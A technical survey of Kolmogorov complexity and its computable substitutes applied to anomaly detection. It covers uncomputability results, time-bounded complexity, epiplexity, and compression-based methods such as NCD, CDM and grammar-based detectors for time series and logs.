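Running programs does yield upper bounds on K(x). Let K_t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts within t steps, or the length of the literal program if that is shorter. A computer can calculate K_t(x) for any t. K_t(x) never rises as t grows, and it eventually equals K(x) because the shortest program halts after finitely many steps. In this sense, K is computable from above.

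The search does not indicate when it has reached K(x). If we could compute from x how many steps were enough, we could run the search for that long and read off K(x), which the Berry argument rules out. The time needed grows faster than any computable function. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2016) studies B(n), the largest number that a program of at most n bits can print. Up to a constant change in n, this is also the longest time that such a program can run before halting. For any computable function f, a program of about log₂ n bits plus a constant can store n and print f(n) + 1. When n is large enough, this program is shorter than n bits, so B(n) is larger than f(n).

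Computing K is exactly as hard as solving the halting problem. If we could tell which programs halt, we could discard the rest and find the shortest program that prints x by running the remaining ones in order of length. Conversely, if we could compute K, we could run programs until we had found a shortest one for every n-bit string, and note the number of steps t this took. Any program p that halts after more than t steps must be at least nearly n bits long. Otherwise, a program shorter than n bits could run p, use its running time as the limit for the search, and print the first n-bit string with a complexity of at least n, which is a contradiction. So to find out whether a given program halts, we can choose n somewhat larger than its length and run it for t steps.

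A program that can look up which strings are incompressible can solve the halting problem, but how quickly depends on the universal machine. *On the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2024) shows that for one machine the program needs only polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the input length. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) constructs another machine for which polynomial time is not enough.

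Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, but it is easy to estimate roughly for most strings. Ishkuvatov and Musatov (2019), in *On Approximate Uncomputability of the Kolmogorov Complexity Function*, study plain complexity, a variant in which the programs need not form a prefix code. Up to a constant, guessing that an n-bit string has complexity n is wrong by more than d bits for only about one string in 2^d. Guessing n − d is better, because it is within d bits of any value between n − 2d and n, and only about one string in 2^(2d) lies outside that range. They prove that no computable function reduces this share of errors by more than a factor that stays fixed as n grows. Searching only for programs that finish within a time limit does not help either, because for any computable limit, a constant fraction of strings have programs that are d bits shorter than any the search finds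 but take longer to run.

This accuracy is useless for finding outliers, because under a fair-coin model the guess n gives every string a deficiency of zero. The outliers are exactly the rare strings for which the guess is badly wrong.

### No useful lower bounds

A lower bound on K(x) guarantees that no program shorter than the bound prints x. *Approximations of Kolmogorov Complexity* (Epstein, 2021) gives a short proof that any computable function that never exceeds K is bounded by a constant. If such a function f took arbitrarily large values, a program could search for the first x with f(x) > n and print it. This program would describe x in about log₂ n bits. But K(x) is at least f(x), so it exceeds n, which is a contradiction for large n. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) shows that the result still holds when f is restricted to a chosen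 computable set of strings.

Complex strings are nevertheless easy to produce. By the counting argument, more than 99.9% of 1,000-bit strings have a plain complexity of at least 990, so 1,000 coin tosses will almost certainly produce one. But no program can reliably identify such strings. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) calls a string simple if its complexity is less than half its length. A program can list all the simple strings by running every program in parallel and recording each output that is more than twice as long as the program that produced it. Infinitely many strings are not simple, but any program that lists infinitely many strings will include a simple one.

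Mathematical proof has the same limitation. Take a formal theory T whose axioms are true statements about whole numbers that a program can list, and suppose that T can express statements about programs. Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, from the early 1970s, says that there is a number N such that T proves no statement of the form

K(x) > n

with n > N. For the proof, consider a program that goes through all the proofs in T until it finds one that shows K(x) > n for some x, and then prints that x. The program consists of a description of T, a fixed search procedure and the digits of n. If n is much larger than the description of T, the program is shorter than n bits, so the statement that T proved is false. Since the axioms are true, this cannot happen. If the theory and the search procedure fit into 10,000 bits, T cannot prove that any string has a complexity above about 10,030 bits,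 although nearly all million-bit strings have a complexity close to a million.

New axioms can raise this ceiling, but only by about as many bits as it takes to describe them. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) considers axioms stating that particular strings have no substantially shorter program. Any one theory with true axioms can prove this for only finitely many strings.

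Chaitin took the theorem to mean that the complexity of a theory somehow measures its power. Panu Raatikainen objected in 1998 that N depends on the choice of universal machine. For any theory, some machines make N zero and others make it arbitrarily large. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff reply that those machines are unnatural. They also cite a 2005 result by Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen, which shows for a similar class of statements that as the statements get longer, the probability that one is provable tends to zero, while the probability that it is true does not. Raatikainen's objection weakens Chaitin's interpretation of N, but for anomaly detection it matters only that N is finite, which is true for every machine.

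### The complexity of the complexity

The complexity of an n-bit string is a number up to about n, so writing it down takes about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a million-bit string. Péter Gács proved in 1974 that for some strings, knowing the string saves hardly any of those bits, so the string contains little of the information about its own complexity. Bauwens and Shen (2012), in *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity*, improve his result to the best possible one: for every n there is an n-bit string x for which the shortest program that computes the complexity from x has at least log₂ n − c bits, where c is a constant.

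Their proof uses a board game between two players, White and Black. Each column stands for an n-bit string, and each row, numbered from 0 to n − 1, stands for a possible complexity. Each player may place up to 2^i tokens in row i, and Black may also blacken up to half the cells in any column. White wins if, at the end, some white token is on an unblackened cell with no black token below it in its column.

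White starts at the top of a column and moves down one cell whenever Black blackens the cell under the current token. Black can blacken only half the column, so Black must eventually place a token lower down to stop White. White then moves on to another column. Black has at most 2^n − 1 tokens for 2^n columns, so White wins.

The game becomes a proof when Black runs all programs. When Black finds an i-bit program that prints x given n, it places a token in row i of x's column. When it finds that the number i has a description shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits given x, it blackens row i in that column. Such descriptions are too few to blacken half the column. White's moves are computable, so each white token in row i gives an i-bit code for its string. A winning token therefore marks a string whose complexity is i, up to a constant, and i has no short description given that string.

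### Confirming anomalies and certifying normality

If the model P is computable, a computer can calculate the code length −log₂ P(x) to any precision. It can also approach K(x|P) from above by searching for shorter programs that output x when given P. Its estimate of the deficiency can therefore only rise as the search continues.

A detector can confirm an anomaly by finding a short program that prints the data. If it finds a 300-bit program that prints a 1,000-bit string, the string's deficiency under the fair coin is at least 700 bits. Anyone can check the program by running it, and no later discovery can reduce that minimum. By the false-alarm bound, a fair coin produces a deficiency that large with probability at most 2^(−700).

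Certifying an item as normal is different, because it requires a lower bound on complexity. To show that the deficiency is below k, one has to show that

K(x|P) > −log₂ P(x) − k.

Suppose a program certifies infinitely many items in this way and never makes a mistake. For any n, only finitely many items can have a probability of 2^(−n) or more, so the certified items include some with arbitrarily long codes. Given P, a short program can therefore search for the first certified item x whose code is longer than n + k bits. The certificate implies that K(x|P) is greater than n, but the search program describes x in about log₂ n bits plus a constant. For large n these contradict each other, as in the Berry paradox. So for any fixed k, a program that makes no mistakes can certify only finitely many items.

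Settling for less than the exact complexity does not help much. Ishkuvatov and Musatov cite Martin Kummer's theorem that no algorithm can take a fixed number of strings, guess whether each one is incompressible, and always be right about at least one of them. Epstein considers algorithms, possibly randomised, that output 2^n different strings with an estimate of the complexity of each. With high probability, at least one estimate is wrong by about n/2 bits, apart from logarithmic terms and a constant that depends on the algorithm. For a million strings, n is only about 20, so those extra terms may outweigh the n/2 bits, but the error grows without limit as the number of strings increases.

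A test can still keep searching for as long as data arrive. *Calibrating random number generator tests* (2021) applies this idea to a stream of bits that should look like fair coin tosses. The test checks the first m bits for every m, searching longer and longer for short programs, and divides the permitted probability of a false alarm, α, among these checks. If the check on the first m bits gets the share α/(m(m+1)), the shares add up to at most α. With α = 1/1,024, the test raises an alarm if it finds a program that shortens the first 1,000 bits by at least 30 bits. Ten of those bits are due to α and the other 20 to the division among checks. The paper attributes this margin, of order log m, to the requirement that the test be computable. If such a program exists, the test will eventually find it, but there is no computable bound on how long this will take.

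### What remains possible

It is still possible to know the complexity of a particular string. A program can store a finite table of correct values, and researchers can work out by hand which programs halt for very short strings on very small machines. Vitányi points out that if K(x) has a c-bit description given x, then a c-bit program computes it from x. The difficulty is knowing which program gives the correct value.

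A computer can narrow the search for the shortest program. Bauwens and colleagues proved in 2013 that an algorithm can turn any n-bit string into a list of about n² programs, at least one of which prints the string and is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest such program. For a string of 1,000 bits, that is around a million candidates instead of more than 2^1000. But the list does not give the complexity, because some of its programs may never halt. Richard Beigel and colleagues proved that any computable list of numbers guaranteed to include the complexity must have a length proportional to n.

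Much better estimates are possible if the data come from a restricted source. Vitányi reports that Peter Bloem and colleagues showed in 2014 that a computable function can approximate the complexity of data from a suitable class of models. The probability that the error exceeds k bits falls exponentially with k. The simplest case is a single known model P, where the false-alarm bound already guarantees this accuracy for the code length −log₂ P(x). But this guarantee is circular for an anomaly detector, because it assumes that x came from P, which is what the detector has to test.

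For real files, Vitányi and Rudi Cilibrasi instead assume that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor can find, and no complicated mathematical constructions such as the digits of π. If so, a file's compressed size is close to its complexity. The assumption is plausible for much ordinary data, but it fails for a megabyte of zeros encrypted with a modern cipher and a 128-bit key. A short program containing the cipher and the key can print the encrypted file, but a standard compressor can't shrink it.

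## Computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity

No program can compute K(x) for every string, but this does not rule out weaker guarantees. A program may be right about most strings from certain sources, or return several candidates instead of one answer. It may also consider only descriptions that a computer can decode quickly.

### Restricting the source

In *A safe approximation for Kolmogorov complexity* (2014), Peter Bloem and colleagues limit the chance of a large error by assuming that the data come from some model in a fixed class. A weighted average of models shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose the class consists of finitely many computable models P₁, P₂, …, with positive weights that add up to 1, and let

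M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

The estimate of K(x) is −log₂ M(x). As with a single model, it is never too low by more than a constant. Since wᵢPᵢ(x) is at most M(x), the argument for the false-alarm bound now gives

Pᵢ(estimate − K(x) ≥ k) ≤ 2^(−k)/wᵢ.

With 1,024 equally weighted models, an overestimate of 30 bits or more has a probability of at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million, whichever model produced the data.

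A guarantee for a single model is circular for an anomaly detector, but using a class of models partly removes the circularity. The detector can test one member P and estimate the deficiency of x as −log₂ P(x) + log₂ M(x). This estimate is reliable for ordinary items and for anomalies that come from another member of the class. If P is a fair coin and the class contains Markov chains, the detector can recognise a record with unusually long runs, but it will miss a record made of the binary digits of π, whose source lies outside the class. Vitányi remarks that the 2014 analysis does not yield concrete model classes for applications, so the user still has to choose one.

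### Short lists of candidate programs

For every string, one of the roughly n² candidate programs on its list is guaranteed to be nearly the shortest. Bauwens, Makhlin and colleagues (2013), in *Short lists with short programs in short time*, build these lists from a bipartite graph that links each string x to about n² possible codewords of various lengths. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and, whenever a k-bit program prints x, permanently assigns x a free neighbouring codeword of at most k + c bits. There are at most 2^k programs of k bits, so in a suitable graph such a codeword is always available.

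To decode a codeword, a machine repeats the whole process until some string receives that codeword, then prints the string. One of the neighbours of x is therefore a nearly shortest program for x. A machine can list the neighbours from the graph alone, without the endless run of all programs, but decoding still relies on that run and may take longer than any computable time limit.

Bauwens and colleagues proved that quadratic size is the best possible when the gap in length to the shortest program must stay below a constant. They also gave a polynomial-time method with a gap of order log n. Teutsch (2012), in *Short lists for shortest descriptions in short time*, reduced this gap to a constant, and Zimand (2013) shortened the polynomial-time lists to slightly more than n⁶ entries. For a 1,000-bit string, that is more than 10^18 candidates, compared with about a million for the slower quadratic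 method. *Linear list-approximation for short programs* (2013) gives a method that produces lists of linear size using a few random bits, with a small chance of failure.

These lists are of little use for scoring outliers. The shortest candidate on a list is at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x, so its length minus c is a computable lower bound on the complexity of x. Any such bound stays below some constant for all strings, so even the list for a million random bits must contain a very short candidate. In general, nobody can show that this candidate will never print the string, so the list can't be used to tell whether an item is highly regular or completely random.

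### Counting small Turing machines

File compressors are poor at measuring short strings. Zenil and Delahaye, in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for Short Sequences*, proposed an empirical alternative for strings shorter than a typical compiler. Hector Zenil and colleagues developed it into the coding theorem method. It takes its name from a theorem by Leonid Levin about a universal machine that receives random bits as its program. If m(x) is the probability that the machine prints x and halts, then

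K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below a constant. The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to m(x), so −log₂ m(x) cannot exceed K(x). The harder part of the theorem is that all the longer programs together raise m(x) by at most a constant factor.

The method replaces random programs with small Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A computer runs all the machines of a given size on an empty tape and counts the outputs of those that halt. If D(x) is the share of halting machines that print x, the estimate of x's complexity is −log₂ D(x), so a string printed by one in 1,024 halting machines gets an estimate of 10 bits. There are about 27 trillion machines with five states and two symbols, and their outputs include every string only up to a length of about a dozen bits.

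The block decomposition method extends the estimates to longer data by cutting the data into blocks. Its total is

Σ [−log₂ D(b) + log₂ n_b],

where the sum runs over the distinct blocks b, and n_b is the number of times b occurs. Suppose one block has a value of 20 bits and occurs three times, while another has a value of 30 bits and occurs once. The total is 20 + 1.6 + 30 = 51.6 bits, compared with 90 bits for four separate blocks. Repetition is the only relation between blocks that the formula rewards. A block that is the mirror image of another counts in full.

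A graph can be written as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The method cuts this table into small squares and takes their estimated complexities from machines that write on a two-dimensional grid. To look for unusual links, we can delete each link in turn and record the change in the graph's total estimated complexity. But a link appears in at most two squares, so the change depends only on those squares and on how often their patterns occur elsewhere in the table. Renumbering the nodes can also change the contents of the squares, so the same graph can get different totals.

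Vitányi objects to the theoretical basis of the method. The proof of the coding theorem uses a machine that decodes a complicated code, and the theorem's constant includes the length of that machine's description, which he puts at much more than 100 bits. The experiments estimate complexities below about 20 bits, so the constant can be much larger than the values they estimate. He also points out that a universal machine may require longer programs than necessary. If a universal machine accepts only programs written twice in a row, every complexity doubles, and the invariance theorem fails. He concludes that the method is suggestive but that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

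Zenil replied in a 2020 review of methods for estimating complexity that popular compressors mainly detect statistical regularities and have weak theoretical foundations of their own. He also argued that the two approaches complement each other because they work best at different lengths. Zenil and Delahaye had also found that the output frequencies of Turing machines correlate with those of cellular automata, a different kind of simple computer.

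This correlation is evidence that the ranking of short strings does not depend entirely on the choice of machine, but it does not bound the constant. The reply therefore supports the method as an empirical score but does not refute Vitányi's point about the theorem. Summing the estimates for many blocks does not make the constant negligible either, since each distinct block can add its own error. If the estimates for 1,000 distinct blocks are each 5 bits too high, the total is 5,000 bits too high.

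### Time limits and one-way functions

The time-bounded complexity K_t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. If t is a fixed polynomial in the length n of the string, such as n², the search for K_t(x) always ends, but for a 1,000-bit string it involves about 2^1000 programs. The choice of machine affects both the program's length and its running time. In the version of the invariance theorem that Ishkuvatov and Musatov state, moving to a universal machine adds a constant number of bits to the program and increases the time from t steps to about t log t.

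Whether a much faster method exists depends on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that, given the output for a random input, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if K_t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that there is a polynomial p such that every polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, fails on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit at least slightly larger than n.

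One half of the proof turns the search for short programs into a candidate one-way function. The function takes a number i and an i-bit program, runs the program for t steps, and outputs i and whatever the program printed. Inverting it for a pair (i, x) means finding an i-bit program that prints x within t steps. An algorithm that usually succeeds at this can find K_t(x) for most strings x by trying each i in turn.

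The other half uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from random bits. One-way functions suffice to build such generators. A generator's output has a low K_t, because a short program can contain the generator and the seed, while most strings of the same length have a high K_t. An algorithm that approximates K_t on every string could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. An algorithm that is right only about nearly every string might not, because if the seed is much shorter than the output, the outputs are so rare that the algorithm could be wrong about all of them. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator whose output is only about log n bits longer than its seed. Its outputs make up at least an inverse-polynomial share of all strings, so an algorithm with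 a small enough error rate must be right about some of them.

Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution. In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima use an assumption about time-bounded complexity to construct one efficient algorithm that predicts the sequences of every efficient randomised program. Such an algorithm would also predict the output of pseudorandom generators, so the assumption must be false if those generators exist.

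Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of JAX, a numerical software library in everyday use, which produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose a generator of this type turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, and its code takes 10,000 bits. The output then has a deficiency of nearly 990,000 bits under the fair-coin model, which makes it an extreme outlier by the ideal measure. The program that proves this is short and runs quickly.

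If the generator is secure, no efficient detector can find this outlier. A detector that flags 0.1% of coin-toss records will flag almost the same share of the generator's outputs, because otherwise it would be an efficient test for telling the two apart. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal item, is therefore very close to 0.5. This applies to every compressor and neural network that runs in polynomial time, however well tuned. K_t limits the short program's running time, but finding that program can take far longer.

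### Learnable structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues instead limit the time that the model itself may use. Their definition starts from a two-part code for a random data set X. Among all programs P that can both sample data and compute probabilities within time T, choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of −log₂ P(X),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a model with this time limit can learn, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

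They prove that n bits from a secure pseudorandom generator have a time-bounded entropy of almost n and an epiplexity close to a constant. If a fast model could encode the outputs in noticeably fewer than n bits, its code lengths would distinguish them from random bits, and the generator would not be secure. The same outputs have low time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity because a short program generates them, even though no fast method can find that program.

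To show the difference in practice, they trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Given a random starting row, the models had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
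| 30 | apparently random | high | low |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | medium | high |

All three rules have equally short definitions, so their outputs have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity given the starting row. But the training loss fell quickly and then levelled off for rule 15, did not improve for rule 30, and kept falling slowly for rule 54.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from such curves as the area between the loss during training and the final loss. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method trains a second model on samples from the first and measures how many bits those samples require. This method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, but the two estimates correlate well on the data sets tested.

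Epiplexity describes a whole data set, so it does not score individual outliers, but it helps explain why some items have long codes. Finzi and colleagues mention configuration files with hashes and randomly generated access keys, which take many bits but contain almost nothing to learn. A detector that adds up code lengths may flag such a file even if every file of its kind contains a random key. By contrast, a long code for data generated by the cellular automaton rule 54 may shrink with further training.

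Time limits also make code lengths depend on the order of prediction. For Kolmogorov complexity, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x. Finzi and colleagues prove that this symmetry fails for efficient models if there are one-way functions that map the n-bit strings onto themselves without collisions. In an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, their model reached the best possible loss when it predicted the later state from the earlier one, but not when it predicted the earlier state from the later one. A detector that predicts the fields of a record one after another may therefore score the same record differently if the fields are in a different order.

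### A shorter code can fit the data worse

Every practical method searches for shorter descriptions and stops at some point. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* (Adriaans and Vitányi, 2009) shows that finding a shorter two-part code during the search does not always produce a better model, although the shortest one does give a model with nearly the best fit.

One of Adriaans and Vitányi's examples uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string bit by bit, moving between a fixed number of states, and then accept or reject it. The data are the 256 ten-bit strings that start with 0 and have an even number of ones. The table uses their code, leaving out constants, to compare three automata that accept all the data. Adriaans and Vitányi discuss the first two, and the third shows what happens if the search continues.

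| What the automaton checks | Total code length in bits | Randomness deficiency in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Membership in a full list of the 256 strings | more than 9,200 | 0 |
| Even number of ones | 524 | 507 |
| Even number of ones and a first bit of 0 | 33 | 0 |

The second automaton accepts 512 strings, so the code has to specify which 256 of them are in the data, which takes 507 bits. A short program can specify the same 256 by listing the strings that start with 0, so nearly all of the 507 bits count as deficiency. The total code is more than 8,600 bits shorter than before, but the fit is much worse.

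This affects outlier detection. The string 1100000000 breaks the pattern because it starts with 1. The full list rejects it, but the second automaton accepts it just as it accepts the strings in the data. A detector that switches to the second automaton for its shorter code therefore misses this outlier, while one that uses the third automaton detects it.

The code length gives only an upper limit on the deficiency. Adriaans and Vitányi show that the deficiency of the data D plus K(D) is at most the total code length, up to a constant. A shorter code lowers this limit, but the deficiency can still rise within it. In the example, the limit falls from above 9,200 bits to 524 while the deficiency rises from 0 to 507. A limit of 33 bits is too low to allow another large deficiency.

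They also give a condition under which a shorter code guarantees a better fit. The saving must exceed the number of bits that the old model's description wastes compared with its shortest program, plus a small logarithmic margin. The full list wastes most of its 9,200 bits, because a short program can generate it, so even a saving of more than 8,600 bits is not enough. Checking the condition requires the complexity of the old model, which is uncomputable. (Their other main example, a single string in three equal parts, is impossible as printed, because it assigns a part of n/3 bits a complexity of 4n/9.)

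Adriaans and Vitányi acknowledge considerable evidence that learning automata by compression can work on real data. Their caution about what a shorter code guarantees also applies to a compressor that scores items one at a time. Suppose the shortest descriptions of two log lines, given the rest of the log, take 100 and 90 bits, and a compressor needs 130 and 115. An improved compressor needs 105 and 112, which is closer to the shortest length for both lines, but it now ranks the second line as more anomalous. The ranking is safe only if the compressor's errors on the two lines differ by less than the gap between their shortest lengths, and no compressor can compute its own error. Developers therefore need to test a new compressor on known anomalies, even if it makes every file smaller.

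## General-purpose compressors on time series and logs

Most everyday compressors, including gzip and zip, descend from LZ77, an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. The compressor reads the data from left to right. At each position it searches the text it has already read for the longest string that matches what comes next, and replaces the match with a reference to the earlier copy. For abcabcabcd, it writes the letters a, b and c, then an instruction to go back three places and copy six letters, then d. It can copy six letters from three because the copy may include letters it has just produced. LZ78, published the following year, stores the strings it has seen in an explicit dictionary instead. After the LZ77 step, gzip applies a Huffman code, which gives shorter codewords to the more frequent letters and references. The compressor can therefore encode a log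 line that resembles earlier lines with a few references, but it has to write out most of the letters in an unfamiliar line.

### Distances from compressed sizes

Let C(x) be the compressed size of a file x in bytes, and let xy be the file made by joining x and y. If the two files share material, the compressor can refer from the second to the first, and C(xy) is smaller than C(x) + C(y). The normalised compression distance, which Ming Li, Paul Vitányi and colleagues introduced in 2004, is

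NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

It is a computable stand-in for an ideal distance, max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}. Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *Clustering by compression*, applied it to genomes, languages, music and handwritten digits, among other things. In the same year as Li and Vitányi, Eamonn Keogh, Stefano Lonardi and Chotirat Ann Ratanamahatana proposed a simpler formula, the compression-based dissimilarity measure:

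CDM(x, y) = C(xy) / (C(x) + C(y)).

*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) illustrates the first distance with the strings x = ababa, y = babab and z = abcefg. In this schematic example, x and y compress to 4 bytes each and z to 5. The concatenation of x and y compresses to 5 bytes, and that of x and z to 8.

| Pair | Bytes saved by joining | NCD | CDM |
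|---|---|---|---|
| ababa, babab | 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 | (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| ababa, abcefg | 4 + 5 − 8 = 1 | (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

Both distances equal 1 minus the bytes saved divided by a size. The NCD divides by the size of the larger compressed file, and the CDM divides by the sum of the two compressed sizes. Hurwitz and colleagues note that other compression distances have the same form, which helps explain why experiments with different formulas give similar results. Unrelated files score close to 1 under either formula. Identical files score close to 0 under the NCD and close to 1/2 under the CDM.

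With a real compressor, strings as short as these would give useless distances. A gzip file has at least 18 bytes of header and trailer, and compressing two strings together adds this overhead once instead of twice. Suppose two unrelated strings each need 10 bytes beyond 18 bytes of overhead. Their CDM is 38/56, or 0.68, and their NCD is 10/28, or 0.36, so they look related. If each needs 1,000 bytes instead of 10, the distances are 0.99 and 0.98.

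### Searching a time series

Keogh, Lonardi and colleagues (2007), in *Compression-based data mining of sequential data*, used the CDM to find anomalies in time series. The first step is to turn the numbers into letters, because a compressor also picks up similarities in how numbers are written. In their example, two of three heart recordings come from patients with the same rhythm disorder. One of these and the unrelated third had been stored with eight-digit precision and padded with zeros, so that pair could come out as the most similar. A method called SAX avoids this by rescaling the series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cutting it into equal segments, and replacing each segment's average with a letter. The boundaries between letters are set so that each letter is equally likely under a normal distribution. With four letters, they lie at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so segments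 that average −1.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 1.5 become abcd.

The search then splits the series in half and computes the CDM between each half and the whole. The half that contains the anomaly should be less similar to the whole, so the program keeps the half with the larger CDM and splits it again. It stops when at most two points are left, which takes nine rounds for a series of 1,024 points. The program is twelve lines long, and its only parameter is the choice of compressor.

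Keogh and colleagues point out that the search assumes a single anomaly and that a large amount of normal data can mask a small anomaly in the first rounds. The search also cannot recover once it has chosen the wrong half. Their printed code compares each half only with the section that remains, so the reference shrinks as the search proceeds. In the last rounds, the program compares files of two and four points, where the compressor's fixed overhead matters more than the data.

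Their experiments therefore use a second version, which cuts the series into windows and scores each window by its CDM with the rest of the series. This version requires a window size. They counted a test as a success only if the method found the anomaly with the first window size they tried, and also with windows four times as large and a quarter as large. They compared it with four rivals: a support vector machine with six parameters, a method modelled on the immune system with five, one based on association rules with five, and one based on wavelets with three. They tuned each rival on every problem for an hour automatically and an hour by hand, and reported its best result.

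The compression method found the one event planted in a noisy sine wave. The support vector machine also found it after careful tuning, and the immune method did in most runs. The wavelet method responded only weakly, and attempts to make the association rules work failed. A second experiment changed the period of the test wave by 5%, which is barely visible, and replaced half of one cycle with its absolute value. Using only the training data as its reference, the compression method found the altered half-cycle, but the support vector machine and the immune method gave higher scores to other places. The paper acknowledges that the change of period could be considered the real anomaly, but other harmless changes, such as a slightly different amplitude or less noise, caused the same kind of error in the competing methods.

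The Aerospace Corporation supplied 20 benchmark series, each with an anomaly starting at point 500. The compression method placed its highest score within 25 points of that position in all of them. One anomaly consisted of missing values, which crashed the rival programs but not the compressor, because it treats "NaN", the marker for a missing value, as ordinary text. In a heart recording of 21,600 points, the two highest-scoring events matched premature beats that a cardiologist had marked, while all four rival methods gave wrong answers. The last test tracked the hand of an actor who repeatedly drew a replica gun, aimed it and put it back. The method identified the moment when she missed the holster and started laughing.

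These are good results for so little code, but they show only that the method gave its highest score to the right place in series known to contain an anomaly. Keogh and colleagues do not report how often the method would raise an alarm on normal data or what CDM value should trigger one.

The formula itself also causes a problem when a short window is compared with a long series. Suppose the rest of the series compresses to 10,000 bytes, and consider three windows with different compressed sizes.

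| Window | Bytes alone | Bytes added to the rest | CDM | Added ÷ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heartbeats | 500 | 100 | 0.962 | 0.2 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 500 | 300 | 0.981 | 0.6 |
| Quiet stretch, common elsewhere | 50 | 5 | 0.996 | 0.1 |

The quiet stretch is the easiest to describe given the rest, but it gets the highest CDM because a window of 50 bytes can save at most 50 bytes. The NCD has the same bias. Dividing the added bytes by the window's own compressed size, which is closer to comparing K(x|y) with K(x), ranks the irregular heartbeat first. The bias matters little for a series that repeats one shape throughout, as most of Keogh's test series do, but it could cause nightly false alarms for a machine that idles every night.

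### Logs and added bytes

A detector can also score an item x directly by the number of bytes it adds to the compressed size of y, a record of normal behaviour. This conditional code length is C(yx) − C(y). *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression* (Wang, Han and Fang, 2011) demonstrates it with gzip. The normal record in its example is the sequences 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1235, which gzip turns into a 30-byte file.

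| Sequence added | Compressed size | Bytes added |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 30 | 0 |
| 1237 | 31 | 1 |
| 32145 | 35 | 5 |

The ranking is right, but Wang and colleagues consider gzip unsuitable for real logs. It searches only a limited stretch of recent text, so it cannot use older examples of normal behaviour. It works on bytes, although the natural unit of a log is an entry. It also finds patterns that cross the boundary between two sequences, such as 34123 in the normal record above, which no single sequence contains.

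Their working detector therefore uses a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol stands for a string of others. Trained on 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1237, it creates a symbol for 123 and describes each distinct sequence as that symbol plus a final digit. The grammar has 12 symbols. Describing 1239 adds two, the symbol for 123 and a 9. Describing 2238 adds four, because the detector has to break up the rule for 123 to reuse the string 23.

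The detector was tested on two real, intermittent bugs. For the web server lighttpd, it was trained on 500 successful requests and tested on 1,000 others, two of which had timed out. The two faulty sequences added 41 symbols each, and the next highest added 3. For the caching program memcached, the three faulty sequences added 27 symbols each, and every other sequence added at most 1. The memcached bug was an incorrect change of state spread over many lines of code. Each step from one line to the next was valid, so a model that looks only at single steps would have missed it.

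Sequence length matters in tests on records of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. For the program xlock, the two attacked processes added 183 and 176 symbols, but one normal process added 776. Per log entry, the attacked processes added 0.37 and 0.38 symbols, and no normal process added more than 0.11. In attacks on named, a name server, three processes similarly stood out per entry but not in total. Two other processes from the attack recordings added only one symbol each, and inspection showed that they were not targets. Wang and colleagues report the top items by total and by rate per entry, and let the user choose the length of each list.

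### Counting grammar rules in a time series

Senin, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Time series anomaly discovery with grammar-based compression*, use a grammar to locate anomalies without fixing their length in advance. They build the grammar with Sequitur, which Craig Nevill-Manning and Ian Witten published in 1997. Sequitur reads a sequence from left to right. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs a second time, it replaces both copies with a new symbol and adds a rule defining that symbol. It deletes any rule used only once. Because the new symbols can form pairs too, the rules nest and can cover long stretches.

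Their example is the sequence

```
abc abc cba xxx abc abc cba
```

where each group of three letters counts as one word. A possible grammar is

```
R0 → R1 xxx R1
R1 → R2 cba
R2 → abc abc
```

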